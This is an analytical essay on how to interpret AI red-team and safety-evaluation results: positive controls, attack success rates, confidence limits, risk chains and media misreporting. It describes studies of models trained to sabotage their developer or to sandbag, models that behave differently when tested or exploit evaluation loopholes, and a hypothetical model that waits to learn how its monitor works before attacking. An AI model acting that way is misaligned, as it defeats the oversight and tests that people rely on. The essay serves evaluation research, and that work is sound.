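Suppose someone applies the stacked test's probabilities to each of the 30 attempts by the six specialists in the invented case, and treats the attempts as independent. Each of the 18 wins multiplies the odds of inadequacy by about 1.6, and each of the 12 losses divides them by 8, so the odds fall by a factor of nearly 18 million. Six people and one document cannot justify that much confidence. Kaur says evaluators are most likely to misuse the theory in their own favour by miscounting in this way.

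It is more sensible to treat the 30 attempts as one campaign. Suppose the testers had agreed beforehand to call the campaign a win if at least half the attempts succeeded. Suppose also that similar campaigns win eight times in ten against weak monitors and four times in ten against sound ones. The specialists' result then doubles the odds that the monitor is weak, so a reader who started at 50 per cent should move to about 67 per cent. The result is much weaker evidence than the committee member assumed, but the board member was wrong to call it worthless.

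### A loss needs a positive control

In the stacked test, a loss divides the odds that the safeguards are inadequate by 8, because only 5 per cent of inadequate safeguards would have survived. That figure depends on having a red team good enough to beat the other 95 per cent. If the company hired a weaker team that would beat only 10 per cent of inadequate safeguards and 5 per cent of adequate ones, a loss would divide the odds by less than 1.1. The two losses might look exactly the same in the test report.

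A *positive control* is a trial against a defence known to be weak, to show that the red team can win when it should. The company might secretly replace its monitor with a version it has already found to be weak, and give the red team the same time and help as in the main test. If the red team loses to that version too, its loss to the real monitor means very little. Kaur says laboratories routinely build suitable reference models, but almost none report how often their procedure succeeds against them.

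Anthropic has similarly tested the audit it runs before releasing a model. The audit uses an automated agent that tries to provoke bad behaviour. A clean audit is therefore like a red-team loss, and is reassuring only if the agent could have found bad behaviour had there been any. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. A human auditor working with the agent had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly.

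The agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always flagged the sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations, but lost the evidence when it combined thousands of conversations into an overall report. At face value, that means two in three saboteurs would pass an audit by the agent alone. Even if the agent never flagged a benign model, a clean report would divide the odds of sabotage by only 1.5. Three saboteurs are far too few to establish these figures, but the exercise showed that the human was essential to the audit.

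Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteur models to hide what they were doing, and they name this as the study's main limitation. A clean audit is therefore decent evidence against open sabotage but much weaker evidence against concealed sabotage. In general, a positive control makes an attacker's loss better evidence only against weaknesses like the one the control used.

Misbehaviour that an assessment missed can serve as an unplanned control for its sensitivity. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the company's alignment assessment. Because the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, METR thought it might have missed similar behaviour elsewhere. METR also thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results.

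### Why the two probabilities are hard to estimate

The worked example assumed its probabilities. In practice, a positive control gives an estimate of how often the red team beats inadequate safeguards, but that estimate depends on how inadequate the safeguards are. Nearly any red team will beat a monitor that is switched off, but it may not beat one with a single subtle fault, and subtle faults are probably the ones a company has failed to notice.

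How much a loss shows depends heavily on this estimate. If the red team in the stacked test would beat 85 per cent of inadequate safeguards instead of 95, a loss divides the odds by 2.7 instead of 8. A win is hardly affected, as it multiplies the odds by 1.4 instead of 1.6. So a company that cites a red team's loss needs a much better positive control than a critic who cites a win.

How often the red team beats *adequate* safeguards is harder still to estimate, because measuring it requires a safeguard that everyone already accepts as adequate. Kaur suggests using an upper limit when no estimate is available. If the parties can agree only that the stacked red team would beat adequate safeguards at most 80 per cent of the time, a loss for the red team divides the odds by at least 4. That is less than the factor of 8 given by the 0.60 estimate, but nobody has to justify that estimate.

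*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect sandbagging, in which models hide their abilities during tests. The red team prepared five models, two of them sandbaggers, and the blue team had 160 person-hours to find out which. The blue team flagged all three benign models but only one of the two sandbaggers, so a flag from that team, taken literally, was evidence that a model was benign.

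That shouldn't be taken literally, because Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models, and only one blue team, to estimate any rates. The test also favoured the red team, which had built the benign models to look suspicious and could train the sandbaggers directly to underperform. The researchers think allowing this direct training is probably over-conservative for today's systems. Even so, counting only the sandbaggers the blue team caught would have missed the false alarms.

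If an AI model behaves better when it suspects a test, the testers' success rate against a reference model will overstate their chances against the real target. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often exploit loopholes in evaluations. A red-team model that wins through a flaw in the test software would have won whatever the safeguards, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1.

Outsiders may be unable to measure either probability. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the company's internal report, so they could question its assumptions but could not run their own controls. Outsiders can still try several plausible pairs of probabilities. If the conclusion holds for all of them, the exact values don't matter much. Otherwise, the disagreement is about those values, and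 arguing further about the attack success rate will not help.

### The overall verdict and the specific flaw

A win under generous conditions may be weak evidence about whether the safeguards are adequate overall and still reveal a real defect. These are separate hypotheses with separate likelihood ratios. Suppose the six specialists found that the monitor never checks one type of file, and the company's engineers reproduced the problem. Kaur treats a reproduced finding as very strong evidence that the behaviour is possible. If the procedure had a 2 per cent chance of producing a false finding, the likelihood ratio is 50. The same campaign only doubled the odds that the monitor was weak overall. Kaur warns against concluding that the first kind of evidence is 25 times better, because the two ratios concern different hypotheses.

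Some testing programmes are designed mainly to find defects. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how Anthropic helped American and British government testers attack the filters that guard its models against misuse. The company gave the testers documentation of the safeguards, versions of the models with no protection, and the filters' scores as they worked. Hardly any outside attacker would have all of this, so the testers' wins are a poor guide to how often outsiders would succeed.

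The defects were still real. Anthropic patched some and restructured the safeguards in response to another, instead of just blocking that one attack. It believes the deeper access let the testers concentrate on promising areas instead of searching blindly.

Not every flaw found this way is worth fixing. Some exist only because of the help, as when specialists get in with a password the testers gave them. Others are real but so hard to reach that a repair would cost more than it saves. The company has to ask whether the flaw would still be there without the help, and whether the real attacker could find it.

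If the company fixes the gap in its monitor, the 18 wins were against a monitor it no longer uses. They are not evidence that the new one is inadequate, but the repair alone doesn't show that it is adequate.

### The dispute over airport tests

Americans have long argued in public about whether the people who test airport security should be exceptional or ordinary. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, used to send out covert testers known as the Red Team. In March 2013, after the testers had exposed problems, TSA head John Pistole told lawmakers that they were "super-terrorists". He said they knew exactly what the equipment could detect and could conceal items in ways that even the best terrorists could not, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Red Team agents use disguises, ingenuity to expose TSA vulnerabilities* (2015).

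This is a fair comment on the overall verdict. If the testers would beat even a good checkpoint most of the time, beating a particular one shows little. TSA also had a good reason for using such testers. According to Good Morning America, an official wrote on the agency's blog that year that adversaries innovate, and that testers often made the tests "as difficult as possible" to keep TSA ahead of those adversaries.

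In 2015, news leaked that undercover testers had got mock explosives and weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The Los Angeles Times first attributed the tests to the Red Team, so a reader who remembered Pistole's remark could reasonably have discounted the results. The newspaper then published a correction, because John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, had told a Senate hearing that auditors from his office had carried out the tests. This made the same results much worse news for TSA, because Pistole's remark was no longer a reason to discount them.

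Roth (2015) argued for realistic testing in *TSA*, his testimony to a House committee that November. In its most recent round of tests, his office had sent auditors "without any special knowledge or training" to eight airports of different sizes to test the checkpoint as a whole under real-world conditions, rather than its separate parts. The detailed results are classified, but Roth called them disappointing and troubling, and consistent across every airport. He described failures in technology, procedures and human judgement, and layers of security that were missing. He also said it would be misleading to minimise the rigour of the tests.

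*Reassessing Airport Security*, a commentary by the security technologist Schneier, argues that TSA could no longer excuse its failures by calling the tests unrealistic. Schneier thinks a 95 per cent failure rate is too high but a 20 per cent one isn't, so "adequate" need not mean perfect. At 20 per cent, the testers would have got through about 14 times in 70 attempts. The attempts may not be independent, since many could have exploited the same weakness, but it is hard to count them in a way that makes the checkpoints look adequate.

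Pistole and Roth were both right about the tests they described. Expert testers are better at finding weaknesses before an enemy does, and a checkpoint that stopped them would deserve a lot of trust. Ordinary testers find fewer weaknesses, but when they win, officials can't attribute the result to special skill. Within days of the results leaking, orders came to revise the screening procedures, retrain every screener and re-examine the equipment, and TSA's acting head lost his post.

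### Which test to buy

A test is worth paying for if at least one possible result would change what the buyer does. Suppose a board puts the probability that an AI model's safeguards are inadequate at 50 per cent, and will let the model work unsupervised only if that falls below 20 per cent. In the worked example, a loss for the attacker in the stacked test would lower the probability to 11 per cent. A loss in the realistic test would lower it only to 39 per cent, so the board would refuse whatever the result and has no reason to buy that test. A regulator that starts from the same probability but can halt the work only above 80 per cent would need the realistic test, because a win for the attacker there would raise the probability to 89 per cent, compared with 61 per cent in the stacked test.

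The choice of test also depends on what the buyer expects, because both tests usually produce their weaker result. If the safeguards are equally likely to be adequate or inadequate, each test has less than a one-in-four chance of producing the result that shifts the odds by a factor of 8. For a company that puts the probability of inadequacy at 10 per cent, that chance is more than one in three with the stacked test and less than one in ten with the realistic one. For a critic who puts the probability at 90 per cent, those figures are swapped. The stacked test therefore suits someone who thinks the safeguards are good and needs to demonstrate it, while the realistic test suits someone who thinks they are bad.

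Higher stakes call for more evidence, and Kaur derives the amount from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. A regulator who starts at even odds, and thinks deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, should approve the model only if the evidence divides the odds of danger by at least 100. Two attacker losses in independent stacked tests divide the odds by 64, so the regulator would need three. With realistic tests, ten losses fall just short, so the regulator would need eleven. Stacked tests would therefore cost less here even at three times the price per test, assuming the probabilities are right and positive controls support them.

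During development, tests that favour the attacker are usually better for finding defects, whatever the budget, because the aim is to find as many as possible while they are still easy to fix. A realistic test makes more sense once the system is in use, particularly if the worry is that staff ignore alarms or that a layer of protection is documented but doesn't exist in practice.

A buyer who can afford both tests should think beforehand about how the results would combine. If the attacker wins the stacked test and loses the realistic one, the two ratios cancel and the odds are back where they started. The ratios also cancel if the attacker loses the stacked test and wins the realistic one, but that combination is suspicious because, in the worked example, it has only a 2 per cent chance whether or not the safeguards are adequate. In that case, the testers should check whether the red team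 in the stacked test was competent before drawing any conclusion about the safeguards.

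## From a success rate to a statement about risk

The specialists' 60 per cent success rate depends on the monitor and the specialists themselves, but also on what the company told them to do, how many tries they had and who scored the results.

### What the rate counts

Suppose a red team has a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt. Testers who count every attempt separately will report a success rate of about 5 per cent. If they instead allow 20 independent attempts at each goal and count the goal as reached when any attempt works, they will report about 64 per cent, because the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. The 64 per cent figure suits an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but if the first failure gets the attacker caught, 5 per cent is the better estimate.

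Published research sometimes mixes the two. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that compared two ways of getting a chatbot to comply with harmful requests. The study reported 89 per cent success for its own method and 31 per cent for an established rival. The rival method produced one response per request, while the new method produced 392, from which software picked the most promising one to score. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has about a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The paper likens this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. The new method may still be better, but these figures don't show that it is.

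In one study, trying each request up to 50 times, with no special method, achieved a success rate of 83 per cent against one model. The best of 17 methods in another study had reached 88 per cent. The two studies scored responses slightly differently, so the comparison is approximate.

Even a precise count can use the wrong unit. Kaur discusses Anthropic's published figures for its older model Claude 2, which gave a response judged worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts, or 1.2 per cent. But the testers had collected five responses to each prompt, and Anthropic did not publish what share of the 1,640 responses were bad, which is the rate that matters to users because they receive individual responses.

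### Comparing two rates

People often use attack success rates to claim that a safeguard has improved since last year, or that one company's model is safer than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for such claims. One is *conceptual coherence*, which means the two rates estimate things worth comparing, with the same definition of success, the same mix of goals and the same conditions for the attacker. The other is *measurement validity*, which means each rate accurately measures what it is supposed to. Running more attempts reduces the effect of chance but doesn't fix a failure to meet either condition.

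The judge is a common source of invalid measurement. In one example, attacks on two systems each succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the attempts on each. Out of 100 attempts on the first system, the judge recognises 45 of the 50 successes but also counts 15 failures as successes, so the reported rate is 60 per cent. On the second, it recognises 38 of the 50 successes and wrongly adds 8 failures, so the reported rate is 46 per cent. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes about it. In a similar case in practice, one research team noticed that its automated judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

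Errors by the judge matter even more when real successes are rare. If a red team really succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts and the judge wrongly counts 5 per cent of the failures as successes, the reported rate will be about 6 per cent, and most of the reported successes will be mistakes.

The goals can also be flawed. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included ten about political activities, and attacks in that category succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten, while seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. A control evaluation could go wrong in the same way by counting as sabotage something that a careful engineer might do for innocent reasons.

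All of this matters when someone compares two percentages, but not much if the testers only want to find examples of failure.

### How instructions change the rate

The wording of the red team's instructions can change the result of a test, but testers rarely treat it as a test condition. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found that instructions varied along 13 dimensions, including length, the use of examples and whether they defined harm. Two exercises could test the same system for the same harm and still give their red teams almost entirely different instructions.

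The researchers then ran an experiment with an AI model as the attacker. They took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. For each set, the attacker produced 100 attacks, and the researchers tried each one on five target models. The attacker, its method and the judge stayed the same. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced a usable response.

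| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples of the behaviour sought | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Explicit definition of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the harm | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

The result for definitions is the most surprising, because a definition seems like something that would help a red team. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a formal definition may trigger a refusal. This result is also statistically the weakest of the four. The researchers compared original documents that had definitions with ones that didn't, rather than adding or removing definitions themselves, and the five documents differed in other ways too. The finding is a good reason to check whether an apparent advantage helps, but it doesn't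 show that definitions usually hinder a red team.

Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model, which shifted them by 1.31. The main patterns also held when a leading commercial model was the attacker or the target. But all the attackers were AI models, so the experiment doesn't show how much wording affects human specialists.

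Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret an attack success rate without seeing the instructions. This conclusion seems too strong for some decisions. Differences of four to seven percentage points would matter a lot to someone ranking two similar models, but much less to a board deciding whether a monitor that fails 60 per cent of the time is good enough.

### How far chance could have moved the figure

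A red team that loses all 30 of its attempts has a success rate of zero, but its true chance of success may be higher. Statisticians express this with a confidence limit. For 0 wins in 30, the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit is 9.5 per cent, because a red team with a 9.5 per cent chance per attempt would still lose 30 times in a row about one time in 20. (This is different from a 95 per cent probability that the true rate is below 9.5 per cent, which would also depend on what the reader believed beforehand.)

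When no attempts succeed, dividing three by the number of attempts gives an approximate upper limit on the success rate. For 30 attempts, this gives 10 per cent, close to the exact answer. For zero harmful answers to 520 prompts, Kaur gives an exact limit of 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174. That limit may be reassuring if a failure is a minor embarrassment, but not if the model handles a million requests a day and one failure could be catastrophic.

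The same method gives a lower limit when the red team always wins. GPT-6.2 Astra won all 12 of its runs against Zero Energy, so the one-sided 95 per cent lower limit on its success rate is 78 per cent. That limit allows for luck in the 12 runs, but it applies only to the conditions of the test.

For results in between, the range can be wide. If the specialists' 30 attempts were independent, 18 wins would be compatible with a true rate from about 41 to 77 per cent. Suppose the company repairs its monitor and the specialists then win 12 times in 30. The rate has fallen from 60 to 40 per cent, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in five even if the repair had done nothing. Measuring rare failures takes far larger samples. Kaur estimates that a tester would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in harmful answers from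 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

All these limits assume independent attempts, but five attempts by each of six people don't count as 30 independent ones. Kaur uses a standard correction for attempts clustered by person, which divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts in each cluster and *ρ* measures how closely results within a cluster resemble each other, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical results. With five attempts per person and a *ρ* of 0.25, the 30 attempts count as about 15 independent ones. If all 30 had failed, the upper limit would be nearer 20 per cent than 10. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide and recommends modelling the dependence directly when it is large. If the specialists also shared ideas, the attempts count as fewer than 15 independent ones.

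### When a stacked rate is an upper bound

The specialists' 60 per cent success rate, achieved with help, is an upper limit on a real model's success rate only if every advantage they were given either raised that rate or left it unchanged, they were at least as able as the real attacker, and the test scenarios covered the real ones.

An advantage given to attackers can make them less likely to succeed. The specialists might spend one of their two days reading the document, or they might rely on outdated information in it and pursue a weakness that the company had already fixed. Removing part of the defence can also remove an opportunity for the attacker. For example, if a network has no staff, nobody will answer an alarm, but the attacker also can't get in by deceiving an employee. Testers can check for this problem by running some attempts without the advantage to see whether the success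 rate goes up.

A weak red team can fall short of the real attacker even with generous help. When Feffer and colleagues replaced their original attacker with the leading commercial model, success rates against the same targets went up. A company that gave the weaker attacker some help and called the result an upper bound would be assuming that the help raised the success rate by more than the missing skill lowered it. This year's specialists won 60 per cent of the time with the document, but next year's model might win 70 per cent without it.

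A success rate averaged across scenarios can understate the risk, because an attacker can choose the scenario that suits it best. Suppose the specialists won 9 of 10 attempts that used one type of file and 9 of 20 that used other types, for an overall rate of 60 per cent. A real model that discovered the difference would stick to the first type and might succeed about 90 per cent of the time. The testers could still get an upper bound by reporting the rate for the scenario that is worst for the defence, provided they had found that scenario.

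Kaur points out that a clean test doesn't show that harm in real use will stay below any given level unless there is some reason to think the test resembles real use, since the failures might all lie in situations the test hardly covered. Kaur also compared two public collections of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. By one measure, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But the real queries came mostly from ordinary users, so genuine attacks may look much more like the test prompts. There is no large public collection of genuine attacks with which to check this.

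Even when all the conditions hold, the observed 60 per cent is subject to chance, so the bound should be the upper confidence limit. The bound also applies only to a single attempt, and an attacker who can try repeatedly may well have a more than 60 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

### From the test to real attempts

An upper bound can also be much higher than the real rate. Suppose the company repeats the test without the document, and the specialists win only 5 per cent of the time. Suppose too that a real model would have equivalent knowledge in 10 per cent of the situations in which it might attack. Out of 1,000 real attempts, 100 would have the advantage and 60 of those would succeed. The other 900 would lack it and 45 would succeed. That makes 105 successes, or 10.5 per cent per attempt:

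(0.10 × 0.60) + (0.90 × 0.05) = 0.105

The committee member's 60 per cent is therefore nearly six times too high for this purpose. More than half of the successes come from the tenth of cases in which the model has the advantage. If the company could keep that knowledge from the model altogether, the rate would drop to 5 per cent.

The success rate depends on how often the advantage is present when the attacker strikes, so 10 per cent may be too low for a model that picks its moment. Such a model may wait until it knows how the monitor works. If it had the advantage in half of its attempts, the success rate would be 32.5 per cent, and if it had the advantage in all of them, the rate would be 60 per cent again.

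The risk also depends on whether the model can try repeatedly. Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 89 per cent if the model's knowledge advantage comes and goes at random from one attempt to the next, and 68 per cent if the model either has it throughout or never gets it. If the company shuts the model down after the first failure, the chance stays at 10.5 per cent.

### How often anyone would attack

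The next step is to multiply the result by the chance that the model attempts sabotage, which the test doesn't measure because the specialists were told to attack. Suppose the model carries out 100,000 tasks a year. If it attempts sabotage in one task in 1,000, the company should expect 100 attempts and about 10 successes a year. If it does so in one task in 10 million, the company should expect about one success every thousand years.

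*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures for chatbots in the same way, by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate per query. It repeats the calculation with three definitions of failure. The strictest counts only harmful output, the next adds other cases where the model should have refused, and the broadest adds gibberish. The number of failures a company expects therefore depends on which definition it uses.

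A longer chain of estimates can connect a test score to a financial loss. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives an example for copyright that combines five inputs: the share of real conversations in which a user tries to get round a model's rules, the share of those that concern copyright, the model's failure rate, the chance that the copyright owner takes action (about one in 1,000) and the likely damages. The example is meant to get the structure and rough size right rather than to predict a figure. The test supplies only the failure rate, so little of the final answer may come from it.

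The number of attempts is often the hardest to estimate, because unsuccessful attackers leave few records. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates in three ways how many attacks a ransomware group makes in a year. The group's working capacity suggests 150, and past successes per member suggest 350. The third method assumes the group needs about 12 ransoms a year to stay motivated. If 10 per cent of attacks succeed technically and 30 per cent of those victims pay, the group must make 400 attacks. The paper settles on 200, giving most weight to the capacity estimate.

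That weighting is sensible, because the motivation method is circular when used to predict successful attacks. It divides 12 ransoms by the success rate to get the number of attacks, so multiplying by the same rate just gives 12 again. If better AI doubled the technical success rate, the method would halve the estimated number of attacks and predict no change in harm. The estimate of 350 also relies on an assumed success rate, so only the capacity estimate is independent of it.

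There is even less history to draw on for an AI model's own attempts at sabotage, but a reader can at least ask for a range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives each step in an attack a low, a most likely and a high value. In one ransomware scenario, the attackers' chance of running their own code on the victim's machines has a most likely value of 50 per cent, a low of 20 per cent and a high of 90 per cent.

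In the same work, the researchers tested their expert review by falsifying three estimates and their explanations, then giving the scenario to an expert with a warning that it might contain false values. Each time, the expert's comments were closer to the original estimate than to the false one. That is encouraging, but one expert and three values are weak evidence, and a reviewer who expects false numbers probably reads more carefully than usual.

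### Caution at every step

Choosing a cautious number at every step of such a chain can greatly inflate the result, even though each choice may seem responsible. Suppose the company's best estimates are two attempts a year, a 10.5 per cent chance of success and a cost of £1 million per success. The expected loss is then £210,000 a year. A cautious official assumes ten attempts, uses the stacked test's 60 per cent and sets the cost at £5 million. Each figure is defensible by itself, but together they give an expected loss of £30 million a year, more than 140 times the first estimate.

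Risk analysts call this *compounding conservatism*, where "conservative" means erring towards overestimating the risk. For example, suppose five independent, equally uncertain factors each have a lognormal distribution, which means that the factor's logarithm follows a bell curve and the factor itself has a long tail of high values. An analyst sets each factor at its 95th percentile, a value it has only a 5 per cent chance of exceeding.

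Multiplying the factors means adding their logarithms. Each logarithm is 1.645 standard deviations above its middle value, so their sum is 5 × 1.645, or about 8.2, of those standard deviations above its own middle value. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √5, or about 2.24, times that of a single factor. The estimate is therefore 8.2 / 2.24, or about 3.7, standard deviations above the middle. The true product would exceed it about once in 8,500 cases, even though the analyst meant to accept a 1-in-20 chance of being too low at each step.

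The size of the exaggeration depends on how uncertain the factors are. If there are five factors and each one's 95th percentile is five times its median (the middle value), an analyst who multiplies the 95th percentiles gets 3,125 times the median of the product, while the product's own 95th percentile is only about 37 times its median. Probabilities add less exaggeration because none can exceed 100 per cent. The worst exaggeration usually comes from quantities with no fixed upper limit, such as the number of attempts or the cost of the damage.

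Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, made this complaint about American regulators' estimates of cancer risk. If five independent factors are each set at twice their expected value, the estimate comes out 32 times too high. They gave examples from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), some of whose estimates assumed a person who was born and died at the most polluted spot and never left it, even to go indoors.

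Their more important objection is that caution distorts priorities. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but regulators overestimate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A, and regulators may restrict the wrong one. An AI company could make the same mistake if it tested one safeguard under conditions that heavily favoured the attacker and another under ordinary conditions. The first safeguard would get the repair budget because its attack success rate was higher, even if the second was worse.

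Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend using the expected value, an average that weights each estimate by how likely it is to be right. If there is a 90 per cent chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the expected value is about 2 in 100,000. That is about a fifth of the cautious estimate of 1 in 10,000 but nearly twice the most likely one, so the expected value still takes the worse possibility into account.

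Research on Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, suggests that the effect can be large in practice. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* (1993) argues that EPA had decided how much risk was acceptable, then issued guidance whose combined assumptions demanded far more protection than that level required. Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997), in *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, examined 141 sites and found that EPA's cautious values gave risk estimates 27 times as high as average values did. With average values, cleanup would have become discretionary at over 40 per cent of the sites where it was required.

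### The case for cautious assumptions

Finkel (1989), in *Has risk assessment become too conservative*, accepts that multiplying five cautious estimates gives a result that is very unlikely to be too low. But he argues that an estimate that is unlikely to be too low can still be reasonable, because rare high values may be extremely high. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about a fifth of the homes exceeded that. An estimate based on a typical home would have badly understated the average exposure.

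He adds that critics who count the exaggerations forget the omissions. Cancer estimates at the time often ignored indirect exposure, such as inhaling chemicals from hot shower water, and assumed that all people were equally susceptible. A cautious assumption in one place may make up for an omission elsewhere. AI risk estimates have the same problem, since a chain built around one type of sabotage leaves out the types nobody thought of.

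The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published a longer defence in 1994, *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*. One member of a committee wrote it for those who shared his view, because the full committee could not agree. It compares making a cautious estimate to leaving early for the airport. Most travellers would rather arrive ten minutes early than ten minutes late, so they allow more time than they expect the journey to take.

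The appendix also has a mathematical answer to the complaint about compounding. The more uncertain a quantity is, the more its high values pull up the average. If the uncertainty is a factor of 25 in either direction, the average is about as high as the 95th percentile. With still more uncertainty, a 95th-percentile value would be below the average, and each multiplication by such a value would make the estimate less cautious.

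The mathematics is correct, so the dispute is partly about how uncertain the factors are. In the example where each 95th percentile is five times the median, the average of the product is only about 11 times its median, so the analyst's figure of 3,125 times is far too high. The average of a lognormal factor exceeds its 95th percentile only when that percentile is more than 200 times the median. The success rate in a well-run test is far less uncertain than that. The chance that a future model attempts sabotage may be that uncertain, in which case a "most likely" value could seriously understate the expected number of attempts.

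EPA's practice was less extreme than the five-factor example. *An Examination of EPA Risk Assessment Principles and Practices* (2004), a paper by EPA staff, explains that the agency generally combined high values for some factors with central values for others, to avoid both underestimating risks and grossly overestimating them. But the staff admitted that assessments did not always make the full range of risk clear.

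Finkel would replace the single number with a description of the uncertainty, so that officials could choose openly how cautious to be. This doesn't always lower the estimate. When EPA proposed to cut its figure for the cancer risk of the solvent methylene chloride by a factor of 9, other government researchers analysed the uncertainty and found that the agency might have needed to raise the figure by half if it wanted a true 95th-percentile estimate.

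A board deciding about an AI model can still use a chain of cautious values as a first check. Ten attempts a year, a 60 per cent success rate and a £5 million loss per success give an expected loss of £30 million a year. If that is acceptable, the board can stop there, provided the chain hasn't left out some other kind of attack. If it is too much, the board doesn't yet know whether the model is too risky or the assumptions are too cautious, and it should ask for the central estimates before it decides.

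## How these results get misreported

Most people hear about a test result after several others have shortened the account of it. The testers write a technical report, and they or a press officer condense it into an announcement. A reporter condenses that into a story, and an editor writes the headline. Each of them has to cut something, and the test's conditions are easy to cut because they take a sentence or two to explain, whereas the result fits in a four-word headline such as "AI cracks hardest test".

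Misreporting can make AI sound safer as well as more dangerous. A company can claim its system is safe because it passed a test, and officials whose system did badly can call the test unrealistic.

### Conditions that drop out

By the end of the second paragraph of its Zero Energy announcement, AISI had given the main caveat, that the models ran without their cyber safeguards and the results did not describe public use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) mentions the missing safeguards in the sixth of nine paragraphs, after the success rates, the fastest time and the costs. It mentions the absence of security staff in the fifth. Someone who stopped after the opening would know that a model had beaten a hardened corporate network, but not that it ran without safeguards and faced no security staff.

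Some of the article's wording also changes the facts slightly. It opens by saying that the model completed "all 12 tests", but there was one test, which the model attempted 12 times. Success against 12 different networks would have been much better evidence that the result applies widely. The article also says that neither model "obtained login credentials", whereas in Thesis9's account the models started without credentials. EconoTimes readers could conclude that the models never got any, which would make the break-in sound less serious than it was.

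The Polish technology site Benchmark.pl left more out of its headline, *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026), which means roughly "ChatGPT broke British defences in 5 hours. Experts spent months building them." ChatGPT is a public product with safeguards, whereas AISI tested a pre-release model without safeguards. The "British defences" belonged to an imaginary company in a simulation. A reader could reasonably think that a chatbot had hacked the British government.

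A more accurate sentence would be "With its cyber safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 runs, with no security staff there to stop it." That still omits the extra access the models had at the start, the lack of internet access and the size of the network. One sentence can't include every condition, so the writer has to choose the ones that would most change the reader's conclusion. A story about whether AI can break into companies from outside should mention the extra starting access instead of the missing staff, because the access matters more to that question.

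A writer can include a condition without making the headline clumsy. Constantin gave only the five-hour time in the headline, but put "with safeguards off" in the line directly beneath it and "simulated" in the first sentence.

The result is still important despite the test's conditions. The NCSC had reviewed the design of the range, so it presumably knew the test's limits better than most commentators. Even so, its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), describes the progress of the leading models as changing the "risk calculus for all organisations". An accurate report would include both the caveats and the official reaction.

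### Five hours against five months

Many outlets compared the time of the fastest run, 5 hours 18 minutes, with the five months AISI took to build Zero Energy. Antipov's (2026) article for the Russian site SecurityLab, *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*, opened by contrasting five months of work on a protected network with five hours of testing for the AI.

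The people and the machine were doing different jobs, so comparing their times doesn't show how much faster the machine is. As Thesis9 points out, the comparison is between building the test and passing it. A teacher may spend weeks writing an exam that pupils finish in three hours, but that doesn't make the pupils faster than the teacher. Five months is about 3,650 hours, so a careless writer could divide that by the machine's time and report that AI is nearly 700 times as fast as human experts. A fair comparison of speed would require timing skilled human attackers on the same network under the same conditions.

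Some writers confused what the five months referred to. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, correctly says that building took five months, but puts this under the subheading "A test built to hold — for five months". Anyone skimming the subheadings would think that AISI had expected the network to resist attack for five months, or that the network had done so.

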